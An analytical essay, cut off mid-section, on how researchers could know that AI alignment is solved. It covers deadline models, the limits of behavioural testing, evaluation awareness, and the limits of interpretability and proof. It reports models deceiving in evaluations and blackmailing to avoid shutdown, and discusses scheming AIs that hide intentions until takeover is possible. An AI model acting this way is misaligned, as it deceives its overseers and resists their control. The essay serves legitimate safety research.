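# Knowing when alignment is solved: unverifiable completion and the decision to stop

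## Deadline models and the finish line they assume

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when no one can check what it does. This is hard partly because engineers build a modern AI system by training a large neural network on text and on feedback about its answers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Training can leave the network with habits or aims that nobody wanted. Such a flaw is usually a nuisance in a chatbot, but many researchers fear that in a system more capable than people at most kinds of work, it could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

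The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, writes in its position statement *The Problem* (2024) that the leading AI companies are openly trying to build AI that can do anything a human can. Its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years and regards alignment as the core problem of AI research, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The same week, an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that AI labs are gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the researcher was correct and that the company has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

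Deadline models treat alignment research as a job of a certain size that researchers must finish before dangerously capable AI arrives. They assume that alignment has a finish line and that everyone can see when researchers cross it. This assumption has had less attention than a belief that often accompanies these models, that humanity either fails at alignment and loses power for good, or succeeds and then uses aligned AI to solve its other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes that belief as common and argues against it on the ground that advanced AI brings many other challenges to prepare for.

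### The basic model

Let W be the work requirement, the total amount of research needed to solve alignment, measured for example in person-years. Let r be the rate at which the field does that research. Counting time from today, the field finishes at

F = W / r

Dangerously capable AI arrives at the deadline T. The outcome is a success if F ≤ T and a failure otherwise.

Nobody knows W or T, so the gap F − T has a probability distribution, and the chance of success is the probability that the gap is zero or less. Now suppose that extra funding brings the finish forward by a small amount of time Δ. This changes the outcome only in the cases where researchers would have missed the deadline by less than Δ. If g is the probability density of F − T, those cases have a total probability of about

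Δ × g(0)

and that is the whole value of the speed-up. Delaying the arrival of dangerous AI by Δ is worth exactly the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that F − T is normally distributed with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 8, so the field is more likely than not to be late. The chance of success is then about 40%, and the density at zero is about 0.048 per year. Saving one month adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If the finish is about 15 years away, working 1% faster saves about 0.15 years and adds about 0.7 points.

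In the basic model, value comes only from finishing W before the deadline. A field that has done 90% of W by then does no better than one that never started, and research done after F is worth nothing because the problem is already solved. That last result depends on F being the real finish. Further work can be worth a good deal if alignment only appears solved, but the basic model doesn't distinguish between appearing solved and being solved.

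### Four published versions

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers problems for which people have very little idea how much work, W, is needed, so their guesses spread over several orders of magnitude. It argues that the chance of success should then rise roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent. To reconstruct the reasoning, suppose each order of magnitude between the smallest and largest plausible W is equally likely. The chance that x units of work are enough is then ln(x / W_min) / ln(W_max / W_min), and one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/x. For example, if we assume W lies between 100 and 100,000 person-years, every doubling of effort within that range adds about ten percentage points, whether from 100 to 200 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

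Cotton-Barratt used this to ask whether safety work should aim at AI that comes within 20 years or at AI that comes 20 to 70 years out. Early AI seemed less likely, but far fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, so each extra unit of work would count for more. Colleagues' rough estimates had medians of 0.22 for the ratio of the two probabilities, 1.5 for how well directed present work would be, and 10 for how much more total work the later problem would receive. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. A second version, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, favoured the later scenario by about half. Cotton-Barratt presented the result as weak support for attending more to early AI, and conceded in an appendix that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit of work". The model treats W as a threshold whose value is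 unknown in advance. More effort raises the chance of having crossed it, but the model does not address how anyone would find out.

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI challenged a different part of the formula, the division of W by r. In Soares's toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years, which adding staff can't shorten. Forty fully productive people would therefore need 25 years, and so would four thousand, although W / r for four thousand people is three months. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares was arguing against colleagues who cited benefits for alignment to defend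 research that speeds up AI.

Soares thought that many people could share the work of studying how existing systems behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is hard to divide up and may even need a new generation of researchers. One critic replied that the examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. Another found the argument convincing only if success means a comprehensive theory. If a less rigorous craft of alignment is good enough for each generation of AI, and that generation can help align the next, the 25-year chunks may never be needed, so how long alignment takes depends on what counts as solving it.

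Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in the same year to put a date on the finish. Fourteen people had met in London to discuss AI safety and drawn their expected dates for AGI on a whiteboard. When they went on to draw dates for solving alignment, it turned out that very few of them had ever thought about it, and the few who had pointed to about 2037. Apart turned this into a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and compared random draws from it with a forecast for "weak" AGI from the prediction site Metaculus. The solution came first in 58.73% of cases. Apart then assumed a 90% chance that a solution, once found, would actually lead to human flourishing, and took an average estimate of 28.73% for the probability of AI catastrophe from 24 people's published views. For any given year it multiplied that risk by

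1 − (chance of a solution by that year × 0.9)

In 2037 the chance of a solution is one half, the factor is 0.55, and the risk comes down to about 16%.

A reader objected that the model treats the two dates as independent, when the same events could easily move both. Apart answered that it only meant to show that such a calculation was possible. The model also uses a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a ten-year spread, which puts about 7% of the probability before the summer of 2022, when the fourteen people met. Taken literally, this means there was a 7% chance that somebody had already solved alignment and nobody in the room had heard. This is only a side effect of choosing a convenient curve, and Apart surely did not believe it. But most people will find it absurd at once, because they assume that a solution would be noticed.

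Forecasters who were asked more directly were much more pessimistic. Around September 2024, the Metaculus crowd gave a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI, which it then expected in April 2028. Metaculus listed this forecast next to Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* Apart's curve gives about a 19% chance of a solution by that date. Two years of news may explain some of the gap, but it seems more likely that the two groups had different events in mind. Apart called the meaning of "solving alignment" a very open question and asked its readers to help define it.

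The most elaborate of these models came from Froolow, a health-economics modeller, in 2023. Froolow added time to a well-known estimate of AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of events leading to catastrophe. In the new version, the outcome depends on which comes first: loss of control over AI, the arrival of alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. Froolow ran the model thousands of times, drawing the timings from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

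The drop comes from the survey answers, about a fifth of which put alignment strictly before catastrophe. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for alignment was 2060, so a model that used only medians would have alignment arrive a few years late every time. A simulation that draws from the full spread of answers also counts the cases where alignment comes first. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe went to other disasters, so the total risk in the model fell by less than 3.1 points.

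In Froolow's model, alignment arrives in a single step, after which the risk of out-of-control AI is zero. Froolow called the single step probably unrealistic and the definition perhaps over-zealous, since people might settle for a solution that reduces the risk to a known and tolerable level. The simplification is fair for showing that timing matters, but it means that the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% measures the benefit of perfect solutions that arrive in time. We cannot tell from the model how much of that benefit would remain if some of the solutions were wrong.

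### What has to be true for the finish line to work

Four separate assumptions hold these models up, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

One assumption of deadline models is that completion is a single event. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, doubts this. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he judged that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes, and denied that the field is missing only one clever idea. On this view, progress comes from many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and instruction following. If alignment improves slowly while the required level also rises, there may be no moment that can be called F.

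Even if there is such a moment, people have to be able to recognize it. Froolow tried a variant in which humanity is also safe if someone invents a test that reveals whether an AI is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-risk situations. This moved a good deal more of the probability from catastrophe to alignment. But a reliable test may be no easier to develop than alignment itself. A commenter on the *ai risk microdynamics survey*, a questionnaire about the individual steps of AI risk, argued that such a test would need tools for looking inside AI systems far beyond those of the time, and that these tools would probably also yield alignment solutions. If that is right, a field that hasn't solved alignment will usually be unable to check whether it has.

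Developers also have to act on what they know. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, once guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of AI accidents comes from situations where researchers have more or less solved the problem in time but the relevant companies do not use the solution. He therefore saw solving alignment as a matter of degree, with a method counting for more if it is convenient enough for companies to adopt. One of Soares's readers similarly observed that alignment is not a vaccine that somebody can give to every AI at once. Other companies and governments will go on training their own systems. In the basic model, safety follows as soon as the research is finished at F, so the model leaves out everyone who would have to put that research into practice.

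The remaining assumption is that the solution covers later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) called most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about alignment in the future. These views conflict only if alignment is a line the field crosses once. Some people who describe alignment as a race against capabilities already allow for this. They consider being ahead at the finish line necessary but not sufficient, because capabilities keep improving afterwards and alignment has to keep up.

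### What "solved" could mean

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, described two ways alignment could succeed. In one, alignment research stays permanently ahead of capabilities, so that the most capable systems of the day are always aligned well enough. In the other, researchers find a once-and-for-all solution that works at any scale. This solution would have four parts: a formal theory of alignment, a fair process for finding out what people value, training methods that make a system fully aligned, and tools for verifying mathematically that the system is fully aligned. Leike expected the field to keep going step by step until it discovered the permanent solution, but did not know whether either path was possible.

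Only the once-and-for-all solution looks like the F of a deadline model. On the step-by-step path, each generation of AI has its own F and its own deadline, and success means meeting all of them. If a field had a 95% chance of being ready for each generation, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of being ready for ten in a row. The chances probably aren't independent, since both methods and mistakes carry over from one generation to the next.

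By January 2026 Leike had settled on a nearer goal, which was to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust to do it. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports large improvements in the measured behaviour of Anthropic's models over 2025 and calls the problem increasingly solvable. But people could still read and understand what those models did, and Leike wrote that aligning systems whose actions people cannot follow was still unsolved. The trusted model would work on that harder problem, so researchers would not have to solve it directly. This moves the finish line closer, but it also makes the finish line depend on the researchers' trust, which may not match the facts about the model.

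Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a more careful definition, under which someone has solved the problem when they meet four conditions. They must have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions end up dominant. They must have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task. They must also have built superintelligent AI agents and be able to safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

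Humanity can avoid failure without solving alignment. In Carlsmith's terms, it avoids the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, and handles the problem if somebody builds them and keeps control but can safely use them only for limited tasks such as mathematics. In either case, humanity may still get the benefits of superintelligence by other means, such as narrower AI systems. If it doesn't, Carlsmith calls the result a costly non-failure and thinks it should remain an option. A deadline model excludes these outcomes because it treats never finishing W as failure.

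Carlsmith's definition is also deliberately limited. It does not require that the methods work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or that safety last forever or even a few decades. One developer could solve the problem in this sense while a less careful rival is about to lose control of its own system. The successful developer gains safe and very capable help with whatever comes next. Carlsmith distrusts more final definitions as attempts to settle the whole future in advance. That seems reasonable as a way of choosing what to work on. But it would be a mistake to use this definition in Froolow's model, where solving alignment sets the risk to zero, because Carlsmith explicitly allows for catastrophe afterwards.

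Shlegeris would rather drop the word "solve". Asked whether the field would solve alignment in time, Shlegeris compared the question to asking whether engineers will solve the rocket alignment problem before the first launch to the moon, when people want to know whether the rocket will get there. The comparison helpfully shifts attention from the state of a research field to the outcome of a particular launch. It is less helpful to the person who has to approve the launch, who needs some belief about the rocket before the outcome is known.

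### Actual and apparent completion

Deadline models treat two things as one. *Actual completion* is the point at which the available methods would make the relevant systems safe enough. *Apparent completion* is the point at which the decision-makers believe actual completion has been reached. *False completion* is apparent completion without actual completion. The definitions leave open which systems are relevant and how safe is safe enough, so someone following Leike's step-by-step path can apply them to the next model to be released, and someone hoping for a permanent solution can apply them to every future AI. But both choices have to stay fixed within one argument. If methods are complete for this year's systems but not for next year's, a developer who applies the old verdict to the new systems is in false completion, even though the verdict was correct for the old ones.

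The two kinds of completion can combine in four ways.

| | Those who decide believe the work is complete | Those who decide believe it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **The methods would make the systems safe enough** | They deploy, and the systems are safe. This is success in a deadline model. | They keep researching. The benefits wait, and a less careful rival may deploy first. |
| **The methods would not make the systems safe enough** | False completion: they deploy systems that are not safe enough. | They keep researching, and they are right to, unless competition pushes them to deploy anyway. |

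A deadline model contains only the top left and bottom right cells. Apart's model comes closest to including a third, because it has a 90% chance that a solution works. Its figures imply a 52.9% chance of a working solution before AGI and a 5.9% chance of a solution that arrives in time but fails. If the people in charge cannot tell a working solution from a failed one, that 5.9% is the chance of false completion. The number means little, since the 90% was an assumption and there is no track record of alignment solutions to estimate it from.

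The top right cell is easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happens in it. But a developer who doesn't know its system is safe to deploy may lose the race to a competitor who deploys an unsafe one without caring about the risk. Demanding more evidence is therefore also risky, at least while others are free to go ahead.

Separating the two dates also changes the value of a speed-up, because Δ × g(0) assumes that the speed-up moves actual completion. As a last example, suppose that actual completion comes in year 10, apparent completion in year 11, and the deadline in year 14, and that the developer deploys as soon as completion is apparent. This developer succeeds. Now suppose that someone publishes impressive test results that convince everyone two years sooner without improving the methods. Apparent completion moves to year 9, so the project seems to the developer to have finished two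 years early. The developer then deploys a year before the methods are good enough, and the result is a catastrophe instead of a success.

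## What tests on existing systems show about future ones

In that example, impressive test results led everyone to believe, two years too early, that the problem was solved. Developers rely mostly on such tests because nobody can predict a trained network's behaviour just by reading its billions of numbers. They put the system into many situations, watch what it does, and infer how it will behave later. That inference can fail partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

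### Clean trials and rare failures

Suppose that every use of a system carries the same small probability p of a serious failure, independently of every other use. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about

3 / n

so after n clean trials a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than this. Medical researchers apply the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who review such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero observed cases do not show that a drug never has the effect.

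Suppose an AI system passes 10,000 trials and customers then use it a million times. The trials put p below 3 in 10,000, which allows for up to 300 failures. The real number may be far lower, but 10,000 trials are too few to establish that. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of passing all the trials, and would then fail about ten times in the million uses. To be 95% confident that the system has at least a 95% chance of getting through those uses without a failure, the developer would need about 58 million clean trials. Ten failures in a million uses hardly matter if each is a rude answer, but even one may be too many if it is a serious attempt to escape human control.

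Aviation engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That sounds absurdly strict, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They then asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

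t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years. By the same formula, the AI system above has only a 1% chance of completing its million uses without a failure.

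An engineer who has good reasons for confidence before a test can conclude more from it. But in one of their examples, someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, and tests for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before starting, so the test contributes very little.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour flight, the average wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well.

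AI developers have an advantage here, because a language model can complete test cases far faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had similarly made very long simulated tests possible in their own field. They wrote that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software, and that the limits depend on the system and the evidence. But once trials are easy to run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is sound and whether the procedure that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted.

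Anthropic's main measure of alignment depends heavily on such a procedure. As Leike describes it in *Alignment is not solved*, one AI agent sets up a scenario and tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another model judges the resulting transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. If the judge detects only a share d of the failures, a clean record of n trials puts p below 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. A judge that detects one failure in ten would weaken the bound in the illustration from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the judge never detects some kind of failure, no number of trials can show how often it occurs.

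### Conditions that no present test contains

All these calculations assume that the trials are representative of later use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no way to use its reliability in one environment to work out its reliability in another. Alignment researchers want to apply results from existing systems to future ones, which will also work in situations that existing systems never face.

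*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, gives four reasons why AI safety is hard to test. Karnofsky wished it were like car safety, where a crash test gives a good idea of a real crash and the occasional mistake ends in a recall. An AI that looks safe in tests may only have become good at hiding what it does, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping. It may behave well while people hold power over it and change once it holds power over them, like King Lear's daughters. It may also be too limited to show the behaviour researchers need to study, much as mice are limited stand-ins for humans in medical research. And even if AI at about the human level is safe, systems far beyond that level would be as unfamiliar as visitors from another planet.

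The complaint about mice is now the most outdated. In 2022 Karnofsky thought that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people in the relevant way. According to Leike, OpenAI's o1 model later showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most of the models in its generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Researchers can now study deception and test remedies in systems that actually deceive, but they still have no system that can take power from them.

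Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their whole argument on that last gap. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the future into a time before AI could kill everyone if it tried and a time after. Developers have to align the system during the first period in a way that holds during the second. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and you test him by making him mock dictator of your town. If he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople were watching him and could have thrown him out at any time.

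Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making an AI falsely believe it could take over, to see what it does, only works if the AI is weak enough to fool. The AI that matters, they say, is one that sees a real opportunity and understands it in detail. With a good theory of how AI minds work, researchers could calculate how much the difference between the test and a real opportunity matters, but they would be relying on that theory in conditions where nobody had tested it. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests over two centuries, yet an engineer who used it to send a payload to another star at close to the speed of light would fail. The only warning was a few small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

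A critic of the argument, in a comment quoted under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, observed that most machines that work in America also work in Australia. Conditions always differ in some way, usually harmlessly. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a reason to think this difference is dangerous, since an AI with hostile aims would gain nothing by attacking before it could win. But if training produced a system that wants nothing its developers would object to, a chance to take over would change little. The argument therefore shows that no safe test can directly establish what an AI would do once it could win, but the probability of disaster still depends on what training puts into the system, which the tests were meant to find out.

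### Systems that can tell when someone is testing them

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel engines to switch on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky uses the case as an illustration and guesses that the regulators caught it by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device functioned. Neither method transfers easily to AI. Nobody should test an AI by giving it a real chance to disempower humanity, and a neural network is much harder to understand than an engine controller.

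Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes the problem this creates. A model's policy, π(a | h, z), is the probability that it takes action a after an interaction history h and an observed signal z. The signal, such as a phrase that evaluators tend to use or an unusually tidy set of files, carries some information about whether the situation is a test. The model need not explicitly think about being tested. A hypothesis about its alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible situation.

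The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluators see behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which the model's behaviour depends on z.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything in the tested set and disagree somewhere outside it.

Tests confined to that set therefore cannot distinguish those two hypotheses. If two policies have the same probability of taking any given action in every tested situation, they are equally likely to produce any given set of results, so no rule for interpreting the results can favour one policy over the other.

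The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Once two hypotheses predict the same test results, the conclusion follows almost by definition, even for a model with no evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness gives us reason to think that such pairs of hypotheses are easy to find, and that more testing of the same kind won't separate them. In the earlier arithmetic, a developer could always tighten the bound by running more trials. But if a model misbehaves only when the signal is absent, ten billion trials with the signal present will show no more misbehavior than ten.

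Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with imaginary agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in later use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and goes wrong without them. A third also aims to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. All three look equally safe in the tests. Santos-Grueiro also showed with a small language model that ordinary training can make behaviour depend on signs of a test.

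None of this establishes how likely such behaviour is. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result, and notes that it applies only if nothing besides the tests constrains how the model behaves outside them. If training strongly favours policies that behave the same way everywhere, perhaps because they are simpler, then the deceptive hypotheses are logically possible but rarely true. Someone who believes this can accept the proof and still put a lot of trust in tests.

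More realistic tests also help, up to a point. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the signal carries about whether the model is in a test or in real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the model's behaviour in the two settings can differ by at most

√(2 × I)

where the difference is the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. A closely related bound is easier to picture. Suppose tests and real use are equally common and the best possible guess from the signal is right 55% of the time. Then the probability of any action can differ by at most ten percentage points. For everyday misbehaviour this is useful to know. For a catastrophic action it is close to worthless, because capping the difference at one in a million would require that the best guess be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

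*Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of evaluation awareness and examined the network's internals to estimate how much it distorted their results. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, they found a training dataset that was causing much of the awareness and removed the data. The final model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If the good scores had come mainly from recognizing tests, they should have worsened as awareness fell, so this is evidence that the improvement was genuine. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with that year's progress.

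Leike gives no rates and makes no claims about other companies' models. An AI capable enough to judge its own situation may also notice whether it has a real chance of taking over. No developer can remove this signal from a test, because a safe test never gives the AI that chance.

### Finding and fixing failures between generations

Many researchers no longer think alignment has to work on the first try, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current methods seemed likely to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, once put the probability of human extinction from AI at 40–50% and later put it at 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

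Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A new model takes a great deal of capital, improves fairly slowly during training and follows a long series of only slightly weaker ones. Leike's step-by-step path relies on the same kind of learning, and the gains of 2025 give it some support. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored as much better aligned than the company's models from May, and Opus 4.5 scored better still. After Anthropic added training material meant to reduce harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, the measured rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

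Boaz Barak gave the fullest version of this reply in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He expects a long series of Bobs rather than one who goes straight from mock dictator to real one. They will start as interns and move up to managing teams, running a town and perhaps governing a province, with real consequences at every stage. Humanity would get only one chance only if all of them concealed their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. If a tendency to pursue hidden goals grows at all, it should grow gradually, and people should see failures of increasing size well before one that could kill everyone.

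For this to work, AI systems have to show their bad intentions before they can act on them successfully. A commenter on Barak's essay described how that could fail. Suppose scheming AIs above some level of ability can reliably wait without giving themselves away, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers would then catch schemers only below the first level. As models passed that level, the failures would stop, and the developers would probably think they had fixed the problem.

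In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso considers a version of this worry and replies that present models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide a plot in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and nobody has seen them plotting to take over. This is a good argument about present models, but it gets weaker as models get better at hiding things. The absence of a plot in a model's chain of thought is evidence that the model isn't plotting only if a plotting model would have trouble keeping the plot out. Barak's position is stronger if models become motivated to scheme long before they become good at it, because researchers would then have time to study models that scheme badly.

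Researchers also have to remove the causes of the failures they do see. Karnofsky imagined developers who change their training method and then find fewer incidents of deception. The AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when it would be caught. One of Barak's critics said that near-zero failure rates on existing safety tests would be a reason to think more highly of the current approach. Another warned against making zero the target, because researchers will feel they are making progress as the rate falls, whether or not they have addressed the underlying problem.

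Ordinary software has been through many more rounds of testing and fixing than AI has, and its history only partly supports this reply. Fixing faults does make software more reliable, but the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each further gain takes more testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell about fourfold with each fault removed. Even if that rapid improvement continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the standard for aircraft, and just finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and some large systems eventually reach a point where the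 next change is as likely to make them worse as better.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a series of small improvements could in principle lead to very high reliability, provided each version changes little and stays in use long enough to build up a convincing record before the next one replaces it. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 eight weeks apart. A short interval is enough for finding common problems, but when a new model behaves differently, much of the old one's clean record is no longer evidence that the new one is reliable.

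Their rule for judging a method by its past successes is also sobering. If a method has worked on all n products so far, and an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable it is, the probability that it works on the next one is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose an alignment method has worked on five generations of AI. The rule gives it an 86% chance of working on the sixth and, by the same reasoning, about a 38% chance of working on all of the next ten. Barak could fairly object that AI researchers don't start from ignorance, because they know a lot about why their methods work. But Littlewood and Strigini thought their own assumptions were, if anything, too optimistic, since the next product may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

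The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is hardest to resolve here. A reply to Barak described a gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if the transition is gradual, the lessons from the first kind still have to carry over to the second. Barak answered that there are many stages between a privacy leak and everyone's death, and that researchers can see at each stage which methods keep working.

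Smooth progress surely helps by making each step shorter. But an AI's choice between waiting and attacking could flip suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly, just as a slightly better poker hand can turn a fold into a bet. A reckless AI might attack with a 10% chance of success because it expects a successor to replace it, which would give the warning Barak is counting on, but a patient AI would not attack at those odds. If developers have used a misaligned model to build its successor, it may not need to attack at all, since it can pass on its aims and leave the takeover to a more capable system.

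Even the optimists expect conditions to change. Leike calls the present situation "easy mode". Once people cannot follow what the models do, developers will be trying to improve scores on tests they can no longer inspect or fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that existing methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than expected, but that many things start to break down when models are far beyond human ability. All the failures found and fixed so far come from a period when people could recognize them.

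### Evidence from inside the network

Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about behaviour, so two systems that no behavioural test can separate may still differ inside. Interpretability, the study of what happens within neural networks, could provide the evidence that behavioural tests can't. Karnofsky thought an AI might conceivably arrange its own internals to mislead people, but expected this to be much harder than behaving deceptively.

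Some early results are encouraging. Garriga-Alonso cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect lies. They then trained a language model to avoid whatever the probes flagged, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso reports that the probes kept working throughout training, even though the researchers did not update them and the model might have learned to fool them.

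Evidence from a system's internals reveals little about a future system unless an internal pattern means the same thing in both. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a shallow habit or something the model does only under test. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system's internals are likely to change as it becomes more capable, and that its successors may be different again. Researchers can check a lie detector against statements they know to be false, but they cannot check a detector meant to recognize when an AI has found a real opportunity to take over, because they have no examples of this.

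Inspectors can also find a pattern only if it already exists. Volkswagen's device was in the engine's software even while the car was passing its test. An AI that would turn on its developers after some future discovery might have no plan yet, and one commenter on Barak's essay imagined a model that briefly decides not to think about takeover because it cannot win. Researchers looking for a plan would find nothing in either case. They would have to recognize the aims that could later lead to one, and know whether those aims would survive further training.

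## What mathematical proof can and cannot confirm

Testers and inspectors examine part of a system and infer the rest, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which programmers trust because it provably puts every possible list in order. If someone could prove alignment in the same way, false completion would be impossible, at least if they had proved the right thing.

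### What a proof of safety contains

Engineers have already proved useful things about neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network reads the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. The researchers proved that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. They defined this situation by ranges of numbers, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a position almost directly ahead. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs within those ranges.

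This is still not a proof that the aircraft won't collide. For that, an engineer would need a mathematical model M of the system, a model W of the world that gives the consequences of its actions, a specification S of the acceptable outcomes, and a theorem linking them:

W(x, M(x)) is in S for every relevant situation x

Katz and colleagues had a model of the system (M) and a specification for the advice itself, but no model of the world (W). If a sensor misreports the intruder's speed, or the aircraft turns too slowly, the aircraft may crash even though the theorem remains true. A proof checker examines only the reasoning from M, W and the specification (S) to the conclusion. People have to judge by other means whether M matches the deployed system, whether W matches the world, and whether S describes what they want.

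### Rice's theorem

The best-known reason for pessimism about proofs of alignment is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property, if that property is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, not on how someone wrote it, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Alignment meets both conditions if we define it by behaviour.

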